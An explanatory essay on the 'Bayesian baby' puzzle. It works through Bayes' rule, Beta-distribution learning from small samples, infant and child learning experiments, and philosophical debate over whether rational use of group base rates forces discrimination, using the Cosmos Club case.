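# The "Bayesian baby" puzzle: can learning from a few encounters justify discrimination?

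## How Bayesian reasoning moves from a group to a person

The "Bayesian baby" puzzle is a problem in ethics and in epistemology, the theory of rational belief. It concerns a learner who has met only a few people from two groups and who revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. The learner may come to expect different things of people from different groups, even though it dislikes nobody and has calculated correctly. The puzzle is whether such reasoning leads to discrimination, and whether it could justify it.

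Adults with far more data face the same difficulty. In an unequal society, some stereotypes will be statistically accurate, and many philosophers have argued that people who follow the evidence will end up with morally wrong beliefs. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2021), in *Normativity, Epistemic Rationality, and Noisy Statistical Evidence*, call this clash "normative conflict" and look for ways to avoid it. How serious the clash is depends on how much the rules of probability require.

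Bayesian reasoning is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman who wrote an essay on probability. Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner's credence in a hypothesis should change with new evidence. The *prior* is the reasoner's credence before the evidence arrives. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The rule uses these to produce the *posterior*, the updated credence.

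The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the hypothesis is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

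The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the rule with a blood test. John wonders whether he has a disease that afflicts 2.5% of the population. That figure is the *base rate*, the share of a group that has a given trait, and John uses it as his prior. The test misses 5% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. John tests positive. His prior odds were 1 to 39 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so his posterior odds are 19 to 39 and his credence is about 0.33. He probably does not have the disease, because most people who test positive are healthy. Of every 4,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, but 195 of the 3,900 healthy people also test positive.

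John had a test result of his own, but sometimes group membership is the only evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on January 1, 2000. The country had about 275 million people that day, and roughly 2.4 million of them died by the end of the year, so the credence that Doe died should start at 0.0087. Suppose we then learn that Doe was 75 or older. That age group made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about ten. The credence rises to 0.082, which is the death rate among seniors. The calculation uses no information about Doe's own health.

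In the same figures, seniors accounted for 57% of the deaths, yet only 8.2% of seniors died. Concluding that "this old person probably died" because "most of those who died were old" confuses a likelihood with a posterior, and Bayes' rule does not support it. The same mistake is just as easy to make about any group that is over-represented among people who have some trait.

Doe belonged to many groups besides the over-75s, each with its own death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* recommends that a doctor start from how common a disorder is in the patient's most relevant sub-population. Ideally, a Bayesian would use everything known about the person at once. In practice, figures exist for broad categories such as age and sex but are scarce for narrower ones, so the choice of group can determine the answer.

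### Learning a proportion from a few cases

Unlike John, who could look up his base rate, a baby must estimate a group's base rate from the members it happens to meet. The standard model for this kind of learning is a coin of unknown bias.

Let θ stand for the coin's chance of landing heads. The learner does not know θ, so it spreads its credence over all the values from 0 to 1. Statisticians often describe that spread with a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The height of the curve at each value of θ is proportional to

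θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

and the average of the distribution is a/(a + b). A larger a shifts credence toward heads and a larger b shifts it toward tails. When both grow together the curve narrows, which represents a firmer opinion.

Now suppose n tosses produce x heads. For any particular θ, the likelihood of that sequence is θ^x × (1 − θ)^(n−x). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood, and because the two expressions have the same form, the exponents add. The posterior is another Beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. The chance that the next toss lands heads is the average of this new distribution:

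(a + x)/(a + b + n)

An estimate of this sort, about the next case given the cases so far, is a *predictive inference*.

In this formula, a and b act like tosses the learner has already seen, a of them heads and b of them tails, so statisticians call them *pseudo-observations*. A learner that starts with Beta(7, 3), as if it had seen seven heads and three tails, expects heads with probability 0.70. If eight real tosses then give five heads and three tails, the posterior is Beta(12, 6) and the estimate falls to 12/18, or about 0.67.

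The new estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency of heads, 62.5%, so it lies between them. The prior estimate gets a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n), here 10/18, and the observed frequency gets the remaining 8/18. With few observations the prior estimate dominates, but its weight shrinks toward zero as n grows. The table below follows three learners with different priors as they watch a coin that lands heads in exactly 20% of tosses.

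| Tosses seen | Starting from Beta(1, 1) | Starting from Beta(7, 3) | Starting from Beta(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first two learners' estimates are still far apart after ten tosses, but they agree after a thousand. The third learner's estimate has barely changed after a hundred. Babic and colleagues use the same Beta(1000, 1000) prior to show how stubborn a learner can be while following every rule of Bayesian reasoning. After seeing 100 heads in 100 tosses, such a learner would raise its estimate of the probability of heads only from 0.50 to 0.52, although a fair coin would produce that run less than once in 10^30 attempts.

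If we replace coin tosses with people and "heads" with "has the trait", the formula gives a learner's expectation about the next member of a group. This assumes that each person the learner meets is an independent draw from the group and that the learner has classified everyone correctly. People met through one family or workplace may not be independent draws.

The estimate also applies only to someone about whom the learner knows nothing else. Once the learner has *individualized evidence*, which is evidence about this person's own conduct or traits, the group estimate becomes a prior that the learner updates using Bayes' rule. An estimate of 0.67 amounts to odds of about 2 to 1 that the person has the trait. Suppose the person then does something that is four times as likely to come from someone without the trait. The odds fall to 1 to 2 and the credence to 0.33, so the learner now expects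 that the person lacks the trait.

### What the rules require and what they leave open

Bayesian reasoning requires credences to be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and to change by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Babic and colleagues describe these two requirements as a minimum standard for rationality.

A common argument for coherence is based on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. This person should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Critics doubt that exposure to a sure loss always shows irrationality, but most Bayesians accept both requirements for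 this or some other reason.

Neither requirement determines which prior to start with, and subjective Bayesians permit any coherent one. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, someone could become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on which coherent prior they started with. Subjectivists reply that people with different backgrounds should not have to agree at once. They point to theorems showing that, under certain conditions, coherent reasoners must expect their opinions to converge as their shared evidence grows without limit. That reply helps little when the evidence is a handful of encounters. The first two learners in the table ended up at 0.25 and 0.45 after the same ten tosses, and a subjective Bayesian would fault neither.

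Objective Bayesians hold that a prior should also be free of bias. Many of them endorse the Principle of Indifference, which is to give equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. For the coin, this suggests Beta(1, 1), a prior that treats every value of θ alike and that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century. But the principle can give conflicting answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If all one knows about a square is that its sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long, indifference over lengths gives a credence of 1/3 that they are under 2 centimetres. Indifference over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 1/5. Defenders answer that at least one of these judgments of symmetry must be mistaken, but they still need a general method for telling which.

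A learner who used no prior and matched credence to the observed frequency would be certain, after a single toss that landed heads, that the next toss would land heads too. In the Beta model, this approach means setting a and b to zero. The corresponding prior is improper because the area under its curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

The dispute over priors reflects a more general one about whether the same evidence can ever permit more than one state of belief. Permissive Bayesians think it can, while impermissive Bayesians think evidence always permits exactly one. An objective Bayesian need not be impermissive, since a rule can narrow the choice of priors and still leave more than one.

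Where people's priors come from is a separate, empirical question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists earlier experience, a general preference for simple hypotheses and innate constraints among the possible sources. People also depart from Bayes' rule, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how readily they neglect base rates. An ideal Bayesian learner is still useful here because, if even that learner ends up discriminating, better reasoning alone will not cure discrimination.

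### From expectation to treatment

Bayesian decision theory combines an agent's credences with its *utilities*, which measure how much it wants each outcome, to determine how it should act. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, a dry picnic has a utility of 10 and staying at home has a utility of 0. If a wet picnic has a utility of −10, going out has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent should go. If a wet picnic has a utility of −40, the expected utility is −5, so the agent should stay at home even though the chance of rain is the same. Utilities need not be selfish, since an agent may prefer an outcome because it is fairer or more honourable.

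Economists have studied how beliefs about groups affect decisions of this kind. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as treating ostensibly equal people differently solely because of their observable identities. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker gave an early explanation based on taste, in which some employers dislike hiring Black workers even when those workers are as productive as white ones. Kenneth Arrow objected that employers without this dislike would earn more and should eventually take over a competitive market. But in later models, prejudiced employers can survive when job searches are slow and costly.

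In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Arrow developed another explanation, *statistical discrimination*, which means treating people differently because of beliefs about their groups, without disliking the groups. The employer in these models cares only about productivity but can't observe it perfectly, so uses group membership as a further clue. An employer who could observe each applicant's productivity perfectly would have no statistical reason to discriminate, but one who disliked a group would still do so.

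Employers who discriminate without dislike can still hold false beliefs about the groups they judge, and some recent models deal with such employers. Explaining the behaviour also does not excuse it. Onuchic's survey describes models in which discrimination is wasteful, because employers and workers have settled into a pattern that leaves some of them worse off and none better off. Onuchic sets these models against the conclusion a cynical reader might draw from Phelps's model, that discrimination is unfortunate but efficient.

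The puzzle therefore divides into three questions. Does the evidence determine the belief, or may two learners who have met the same people expect different things of the next one? Does the belief determine the act, given that the same degree of belief can support opposite choices? And when someone acts on a belief about a group, is the act permissible?

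## An infant who has met only five people

"Bayesian baby" is an informal name for the simplest form of the puzzle. In a constructed example, an infant has met only five adults, who belong to two groups that differ visibly, such as in hair colour. The three adults from group A all soothed the infant, and the two from group B both gave it painful injections. Another adult from group B now approaches. How likely should the infant think it is that this person will hurt it? The injections may well have protected it from disease, but the infant can't know that, so "harm" here means only an encounter that hurts.

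Nobody has told the infant anything about B adults, so it has only its memory of these five meetings to go on.

### How the prior sets the expected chance of harm

Suppose the infant keeps a separate estimate for each group and starts both from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). By the predictive formula, the chance that the next B adult hurts the infant is (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. For the next A adult, the chance is 1/(2 + 3) = 0.20. Both estimates were 0.50 before the infant met anyone, so five meetings have produced a gap of 55 percentage points.

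A starting estimate of 0.50 is pessimistic, since it means expecting half of all adults to cause pain. An infant that starts from Beta(1, 9) behaves as if it had already met ten adults from each group and been hurt by one in each. After the same five meetings, it estimates the probability of pain at 3/12 = 0.25 for the next B adult and 1/13, or about 0.08, for the next A adult. It still rates B adults as roughly three times as risky as A adults, but it expects the next adult from either group to be harmless.

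The infant could also ignore the groups and treat the five adults as one sample in which two people hurt it. With a uniform prior, it would then estimate a 3/7 (0.43) chance that any given adult will hurt it. It would fear B adults less and A adults more than an infant that starts from the same prior but separates the groups. If the groups differ, its estimate will be wrong for both.

All of these estimates are coherent, but Silva (2018), in *A Bayesian explanation of the irrationality of sexist and racist beliefs*, doubts that coherence alone makes a set of beliefs fully rational. Silva adds that people should, other things being equal, match their credences to the objective chances. This requirement would help an infant who knew what proportion of B adults cause pain, but this infant is trying to estimate that proportion from two cases.

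### Is the group relevant at all?

So far the infant has assumed either that the groups may differ or that they do not. It could instead treat this as unknown and compare two hypotheses, one in which each group has its own rate of harm and one in which everyone shares a single rate. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the probability of the five meetings under each hypothesis, which it can calculate one meeting at a time with the predictive formula.

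If groups A and B have separate rates, each with a uniform prior, the first B adult hurts the infant with probability 1/2 and the second, given the first, with probability 2/3, so the probability that both hurt it is 1/3. The three A adults soothe it with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, each given the earlier ones, so the probability that all three soothe it is 1/4. The probability of all five outcomes is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

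With a single shared rate, the two painful meetings again have a probability of 1/3. But they now also lower the probability that an A adult soothes, so the three soothing meetings have probabilities of only 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which multiply to 1/20. The total is 1/3 × 1/20, or 1/60. The order of the meetings does not change either total. Since 1/12 is five times 1/60, the data favour "group matters" by 5 to 1.

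An infant that began with a credence of 0.5 in "group matters" now has a credence of 5/6. To predict what the newcomer will do, it weights each hypothesis's estimate by its credence in that hypothesis, which gives 5/6 × 0.75 + 1/6 × 0.43 = 0.70. The same method gives 0.24 for an A adult. If the infant began with a credence of 0.05, its odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a credence of about 0.21, and its estimates are 0.50 for a B adult and 0.38 for an A adult.

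| What the infant assumes | Chance of harm from next B adult | Chance of harm from next A adult |
|---|---|---|
| Groups separate, Beta(1, 1) priors | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Groups separate, Beta(1, 9) priors | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Group ignored, Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Prior of 0.5 that group matters, Beta(1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Prior of 0.05 that group matters, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Even the figure of 5 to 1 depends on a prior. With a Beta(1, 9) prior throughout, the same five meetings favour "group matters" by only about 1.7 to 1, because an infant that expects little harm from anyone finds the A adults' kindness unsurprising under either hypothesis.

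The infant has good reason to start with a low credence that any particular grouping matters. Adults differ in many traits, including height, hair, glasses and voice. Suppose each trait divides people evenly and has nothing to do with harm. The chance that a given trait separates these two adults from these three is 2 in 32, or 1 in 16. An infant that attends to twenty such traits has about a 72% chance of finding at least one that fits its experience perfectly. If it starts with a credence of 0.5 that exactly one of ten traits matters, and has no idea which, its credence in each is 0.05.

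The infant could learn such a prior rather than be born with it. Perfors and colleagues (2011), in a tutorial on Bayesian models of child development, describe how a learner can acquire its expectations from earlier learning. A child who has repeatedly found that hair colour predicts nothing about people has reason to doubt that it predicts anything this time.

Children do not treat every visible difference as marking a social group. In experiments by Baron and colleagues (2014), younger children did not form new social categories from visual cues alone, but needed a shared noun for the group's members. The differences children use also depend on local custom. *The Impact of Children's Race on 5- to 7-year-olds' Inductive Reasoning*, a conference abstract, cites earlier findings that children in Israel draw inferences about people from ethnicity, while children in Northern Ireland draw them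 from religion. Israeli children in ethnically integrated schools rely on ethnicity less. The infant in the example was given its division into A and B, but real children seem to learn from other people which divisions to use.

### Did the group hurt, or the clinic?

If the infant met both B adults in a clinic and all three A adults at home, group and setting are *confounded*. They vary together, so a difference due to one looks exactly like a difference due to the other. The hypotheses "B adults hurt" and "clinics hurt" give the five meetings the same probability, so there is no way to choose between them by calculation.

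The two hypotheses disagree only about combinations the infant has not yet met. If the infant gives them equal priors, it should still give them equal credence after the five meetings, and so average their estimates.

| Next encounter | If group matters | If setting matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adult in a clinic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B adult at home | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| A adult in a clinic | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
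| A adult at home | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A B adult who visits the infant at home therefore gets 0.475 instead of 0.75, and so does an A adult in a clinic. If the infant recoils from the first and smiles at the second, its experience can't justify the difference, because that experience supports the same estimate for both. The infant must already have thought group the more likely explanation.

More meetings of the same kind would not show the infant whether harm depends on the group or the place. Suppose it goes on to meet 200 B adults in clinics, all of whom hurt it, and 300 A adults at home, all of whom soothe it. It would then estimate the probability of harm from a B adult at home at 0.499, because harm would be nearly certain if the group matters, safety would be nearly certain if the place matters, and the infant would be no closer to knowing which does. The theorems about opinions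 converging as evidence accumulates do not apply here, since they require evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. Meeting one B adult who soothed the infant at home would be more informative than all 500 meetings. Added to the original five, that meeting would lower the estimate for the next B adult at home from 0.475 to 0.27.

The infant's record of the past is accurate, since every B adult it met did hurt it. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is in applying what it learned at the clinic to the home. The philosopher Jessie Munton has studied this kind of step, and Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* discusses how nominally accurate beliefs about demographic groups can go wrong when people apply them to new situations.

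Attention to setting can also protect a prejudice. Silva discusses Solomon, an example other philosophers had already used. Solomon grows up in an isolated town where everyone he trusts tells him that women are less intelligent than men, and what he observes there seems to confirm it. He then goes to university in a city and meets many intelligent women. Several philosophers think it would be irrational for him to keep his belief. Endre Begby replied that Solomon might already have expected to find intelligent women at a university, even while thinking women in general less intelligent. In that case, meeting them should barely change his mind, because he can explain it by the setting, as the infant might explain its bad encounters.

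Silva accepts that this is possible but argues that the conditions for it do not plausibly hold in ordinary cases. The infant's case suggests one check. Someone who attributes every encounter that contradicts a stereotype to the setting, and every encounter that confirms it to the group, should either have a reason for the difference or put both explanations to the same test.

### When an expectation justifies recoiling

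Whatever number the infant arrives at, it still has to decide what to do. Let p be its credence that the approaching adult will hurt it. Recoiling from a harmless person has a cost, c, such as a lost cuddle. Failing to recoil from a harmful one has a cost, h. Suppose for simplicity that recoiling from a harmful person prevents the harm and costs nothing. Recoiling then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and staying put has an expected cost of ph. Recoiling is worth it only if ph is larger than (1 − p)c, which means

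p > c/(c + h)

If c is four times h, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The infant depends on adults for food and comfort, so it may lose more by shrinking from a kind adult than by getting a painful injection. At this threshold, even the most fearful infant in the first table, with its estimate of 0.75, should stay put. If h is instead nine times c, the threshold falls to 0.1. An infant with Beta(1, 9) priors should then recoil from the B adult, although it is less fearful and puts the chance of harm at only 0.25.

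The infant treats the two groups differently only when its threshold lies between its estimates for them. With separate uniform priors, it recoils from B adults but not A adults at any threshold from 0.20 up to 0.75. An infant with a prior of 0.05 that group matters does so only between 0.38 and 0.50. Within that narrower range, the two infants act alike despite their different estimates. At a threshold of 0.3, the second infant would recoil from everybody, and at 0.6 from nobody.

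Besides recoiling or staying put, an infant can go still or look to a parent's face. The infant loses little by responding in these ways if the stranger is harmless, so a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify them. Recoiling also has a disadvantage that c, as defined here, leaves out, which is that an infant that avoids B adults learns nothing more about them. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that choosing among groups to get the most from one's encounters can be enough to produce false stereotypes. A threshold based only on the infant's own losses also does not settle whether a harmless B adult has a fair complaint about how the infant treats them.

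### What real infants make of a small sample

The infant in the example has abilities that real infants may lack, such as keeping track of who treated it well. Some evidence suggests that babies notice how others behave. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, estimates that they prefer a helpful character to an unhelpful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, larger studies found smaller effects, and a recent attempt by many laboratories to replicate the finding failed.

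The calculations also assumed that the five adults were drawn at random from their groups. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested whether babies think about how a sample was chosen. They studied 130 infants aged 13 to 18 months. An experimenter showed each infant a clear-fronted box of blue and yellow balls, took out one or more blue balls and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball that could not squeak, and the researchers counted how often the infant squeezed it over the next 30 seconds. An infant who expected yellow balls to squeak should squeeze more.

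Their model compares the hypothesis that all the balls squeak with the hypothesis that only the blue ones do. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number of blue balls that the experimenter takes out, and α the infant's prior credence that she is deliberately picking balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, then picking squeaky balls is no different from picking at random, and a run of n blue balls has probability β^n. If only the blue balls squeak, the run is certain when she picks squeaky balls, and has probability β^n when she picks at random. The likelihood ratio for "all squeak" over "only blue squeak" is therefore

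L = β^n / (α + (1 − α)β^n)

A lower L means stronger evidence that yellow balls are silent. With α at 0.5, L is 0.59 when three blue balls come from a mostly blue box, which is weak evidence. It falls to 0.03 when they come from a mostly yellow box, because random picking would rarely produce three blue balls there. The table below compares the model with what the infants did.

| Share of blue balls in box | Blue balls taken | How the experimenter took them | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball | Average squeezes |
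|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | Reached in | 0.59 | 80% | 2.53 |
| 25% | 3 | Reached in | 0.03 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 25% | 3 | Reached in (repeat) | 0.03 | 38% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2 | Reached in | 0.12 | 47% | 1.35 |
| 25% | 1 | Reached in | 0.40 | 82% | 2.12 |
| 25% | 1 | Reached in, squeezed it six times | 0.40 | 82% | 2.41 |
| 25% | 3 | Shook them out of the box | 1.00 | 76% | 3.53 |
| 75% | 3 | Searched and chose with care | 0.42 | 73% | 2.13 |

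Infants who saw the experimenter reach into the mostly yellow box and take out three blue balls usually did not squeeze the yellow ball. Seeing one blue ball taken out did not have this effect, even when the experimenter squeezed it six times, so the amount of squeaking did not explain the result. When three blue balls fell out of the same box as it was shaken, apparently by accident, the infants went back to squeezing the yellow ball, even though only the way of drawing the balls had changed.

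Across the eight conditions, the average number of squeezes correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions. A version of the model in which infants always assume deliberate picking did nearly as well (0.92), but one in which they always assume random picking did not predict the squeezes (−0.07). The evidence that infants respond by degrees is weaker, because the differences in average squeezes came mainly from infants who did not squeeze at all. A good fit also does not mean that a baby computes likelihood ratios.

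Other methods give less impressive results. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* measured children's pupils, which widen at surprising events, while the children watched characters pick items from a collection. The 18-month-olds showed no difference in response. The characters were not human, which may be why the toddlers did not expect them to pick with a purpose.

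If real infants are as alert as Gweon and colleagues' results suggest, the infant in the example can also consider why it met the people who hurt it. The clinic sent them because they give injections, and it would have done so however rare painful adults were among B adults. The infant can therefore learn almost nothing from the pain about the rate of harm in group B. It could still learn something from the fact that both people the clinic sent were B adults, but if nearly everyone in town is a B adult, that is no more remarkable than drawing blue balls from a mostly blue box. To conclude from "the people who inject me are B" that "B adults inject me" is to confuse a likelihood with a posterior, as in the case of the elderly and the death rate.

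### How children decide whom a rule covers

Work on older children addresses more directly whether group matters. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) asked how people learn whether a rule applies to everyone or only to some. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 an island with about a hundred inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one as breaking a rule. Participants had to judge whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

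Their model assumes that the four examples come at random from everyone who is breaking the rule. If the rule covers the whole island, it is a coincidence that all four belong to one group, and the smaller the group, the greater the coincidence. For a group that makes up a share β of the island's population, the evidence favours the narrow rule by (1/β)^4 to 1. That is 625 to 1 when the group's share is 20%, 16 to 1 at 50%, and about 2.4 to 1 at 80%.

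Adults followed this pattern, but they applied the rule to the other group more often than it predicts. They did so 28% of the time when the four examples came from a group that made up 20% of the population, 39% when it made up half and 48% when it made up 80%. A learner with equal priors would give a rule for everyone credences of less than 0.01, 0.06 and 0.29. Children favoured a rule for everyone even more than adults did. In the 20% condition, 5- and 6-year-olds applied it to the other group 66% of the time and 7- and 8-year-olds 38% of the time. The younger children's answers to these questions did not depend on the size of the group, although some sensitivity to it appeared when children put the rule into their own words.

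To explain the gap, Partington and colleagues propose that people start out expecting rules to be inclusive. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, had already run the model on the same adult data with priors of up to 200 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule. Even with the strongest of these priors, the model favours the narrow rule once the group falls below a quarter of the island, since four examples from a group of that size favour the narrow rule by 256 to 1. For groups between about 25% and 85% of the island, which rule the model favours depends largely on the prior.

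Like the infant that began with a credence of 0.05 that group matters, these learners start out expecting people to be alike and need strong evidence to change their minds. The comparison is imperfect because the share of people who gave an answer may not reflect one learner's credence. A mixture of confident people who disagree would produce the same figures. A rule about ribbons is also less serious than a threat of pain. Partington and colleagues claim only that a built-in tribal bias is not needed to explain how people learn narrow rules, and they leave open that such biases may operate in real life.

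### Why looking longer is not prejudice

Reports of "racist babies" suggest that infants favor some races over others before they can talk. Most of the evidence for this concerns where infants look. Babies can tell people apart. *Mapping Research on Early Ethnic-Racial Awareness Development Among Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 review of 168 studies, found only nine in which infants and toddlers failed to distinguish people by physical features or language, and two of the nine involved newborns.

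Which faces an infant looks at longest depends on whom it sees every day. *Do infants show social preferences for people differing in race?* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2011) reviews work in which Black infants living in Africa looked longer at Black faces than at white ones, while Ethiopian infants born in Israel looked equally at both. Infants with a female main carer looked longer at women's faces, while those with a male main carer might not. But *Meta-analytic review of infants' preferential attention to familiar and unfamiliar face types* (2019) found small effects that were inconsistent across studies, and many infants begin to favour unfamiliar faces towards the end of the first year.

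A study of mothers' faces shows that looking time is a poor measure of infants' affection. In *Variations in face experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic affect infants' preference*, infants in Tokyo saw their mother's face beside a stranger's. When both women wore masks, the infants spent 58% of their looking time on their mother. When neither did, they spent 50%, the level expected by chance, but this is not evidence that they lacked affection for their unmasked mothers.

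Kinzler and Spelke therefore showed 24 white 10-month-olds a film of a Black woman and a white woman who each smiled and held out the same toy. As the toys left the screen, two real ones appeared in front of the infant, who could reach for either. Over four trials, the infants took an average of 1.66 toys from the Black woman and 1.29 from the white woman, a difference that chance could easily produce. Eleven infants took more from the Black woman, six took more from the white woman, and seven took equally from both. In a second experiment, children aged two and a half gave toys equally to the two women. White children said they preferred the white woman only in the third experiment, which tested 5-year-olds.

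Twenty-four infants are too few to rule out a slight racial preference, and all of them were white. But the same method had detected a language preference in earlier work, in which 10-month-olds in the United States reached for the toy that an English speaker offered and those in France reached for the French speaker's. Infants could perceive race as readily as language, but only language affected whom they chose.

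One result does seem to fit the Bayesian baby. Davis Science Says' *No, your baby is not racist* describes an experiment from the psychologist Kang Lee's laboratory, in which infants watched a woman glance toward where a picture of an animal might appear. When her glance was always right, infants followed it equally often whatever her race. When it was always wrong, they did not follow it at all. They followed a woman of their own race more only when she was right some of the time. A learner would behave this way if it had a stronger prior about familiar kinds of people and relied on it only when the person in front of it gave unclear evidence. Another possible explanation is that infants find familiar faces easier to read. On either explanation, race made no difference when infants had clear evidence about the individual.

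Lee does not know whether such early leanings grow into adult prejudice. Infants can distinguish both gender and race by three months, but very young children seem to care about gender and not about race, as Shutts (2015) points out in *Young Children's Preferences*. White children don't reliably prefer their own racial group until the age of 4 or 5. If prejudice grew simply by each face adding a little to an infant's statistics, social preferences should instead follow whatever differences infants can see. Shutts finds little support for the idea that children develop group biases just by looking at the world and preferring people who resemble them.

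## A club guest mistaken for staff

In the summer of 1995, the White House told the historian John Hope Franklin that President Clinton would award him the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honour in the United States. Franklin was the author of *From Slavery to Freedom* and had been the first Black member of the Cosmos Club, a social club in Washington, D.C. On the night before the ceremony, he hosted a dinner there for a few friends. As they walked through the club, a white woman called him over, gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin recalls in his memoir that he patiently suggested she try a uniformed attendant, and that all the attendants were in uniform.

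Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) made the story a standard example in philosophy. Nearly all of the club's many attendants were Black men, but very few of its members were. The woman was wrong about Franklin, but Gendler suggests she may have been right about the probabilities. A regular visitor would have had plenty of data, whereas the infant had met only two B adults.

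### What the head count supports

In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu gives numbers for a similar club. On a busy night it holds 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. The odds that a randomly chosen person is staff are 1 to 10. Suppose we then see that the person is Black. All the staff are Black but only 1% of the guests are, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The odds become 10 to 1, which gives a credence of about 0.91 that the person is staff.

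The credence is high because so few of the guests are Black. If 50 of them were, it would be only 0.5, even though all the staff would still be Black. Someone who reasons "the staff here are Black, so this Black man is staff" has confused the probability that a staff member is Black with the probability that a Black man at the club is staff, and may do so even when the conclusion is probable.

The woman at the Cosmos Club also had evidence about Franklin himself, who was wearing a suit. Suppose that one attendant in fifty is out of uniform at any moment, perhaps because a shift has just begun, and that guests never wear the uniform. The suit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which lowers the odds that he is staff from 10:1 to 1:5, a credence of 0.17. Given the same starting odds, a man in a suit is probably staff only if more than one attendant in ten is out of uniform. On the simplest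 reading of the story, the woman made an ordinary mistake by letting a statistic about race outweigh better evidence that she could see.

Basu rules out this reading by giving the invented club a dress code that requires both male guests and male staff to wear tuxedos. Race is then the only clue, and it favours "staff" by 10 to 1. What, if anything, is wrong with inferring from race that a man is staff in that case?

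Gendler points out that readers make a similar inference. Many guess from the title of Franklin's book or from the coat check that he was Black, before she mentions it. They are right, but the statistical evidence for their guess may be weaker than the evidence for the woman's. Gendler looked up a guide to the best books on the history of slavery, and as far as she could tell, none of the seven authors it listed was of African descent.

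### The argument for a "sad conclusion"

The CIA teaches its analysts not to ignore base rates, and Gendler's argument starts from this rule. A fairly reliable pilot who reports a rare kind of enemy jet is probably mistaken, just as John was probably healthy despite his positive blood test. The argument applies the rule to people roughly as follows.

1. A rational person takes base rates into account.
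2. In a society structured by race, some traits are more common in some racial groups than in others.
3. A rational person who knows this will have different credences about members of different groups.
4. These credences, and the mental associations that come with them, will lead the person to behave differently towards members of different groups.
5. Treating people differently by race is inequitable.
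6. In such a society, therefore, it is "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

Gendler's own example for the second step is crime, and she attributes the differences in crime rates to the country's history of racial injustice. Someone who tries to avoid the problem by never learning the figures is choosing to stay ignorant of a striking fact about society, and Gendler counts that as a failure of rationality too. She heads the last part of her paper "The sad conclusion".

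The third step assumes that rationality determines how a person should respond to the statistics. Coherence and Bayes' rule alone do not determine this, and Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, reject the sad conclusion, arguing that rationality permits other priors. The choice of prior matters less when someone knows the exact head count. If 50 of the 55 Black people in a building are staff, and nothing distinguishes this man from the other 54, a credence far from 0.91 needs a special explanation.

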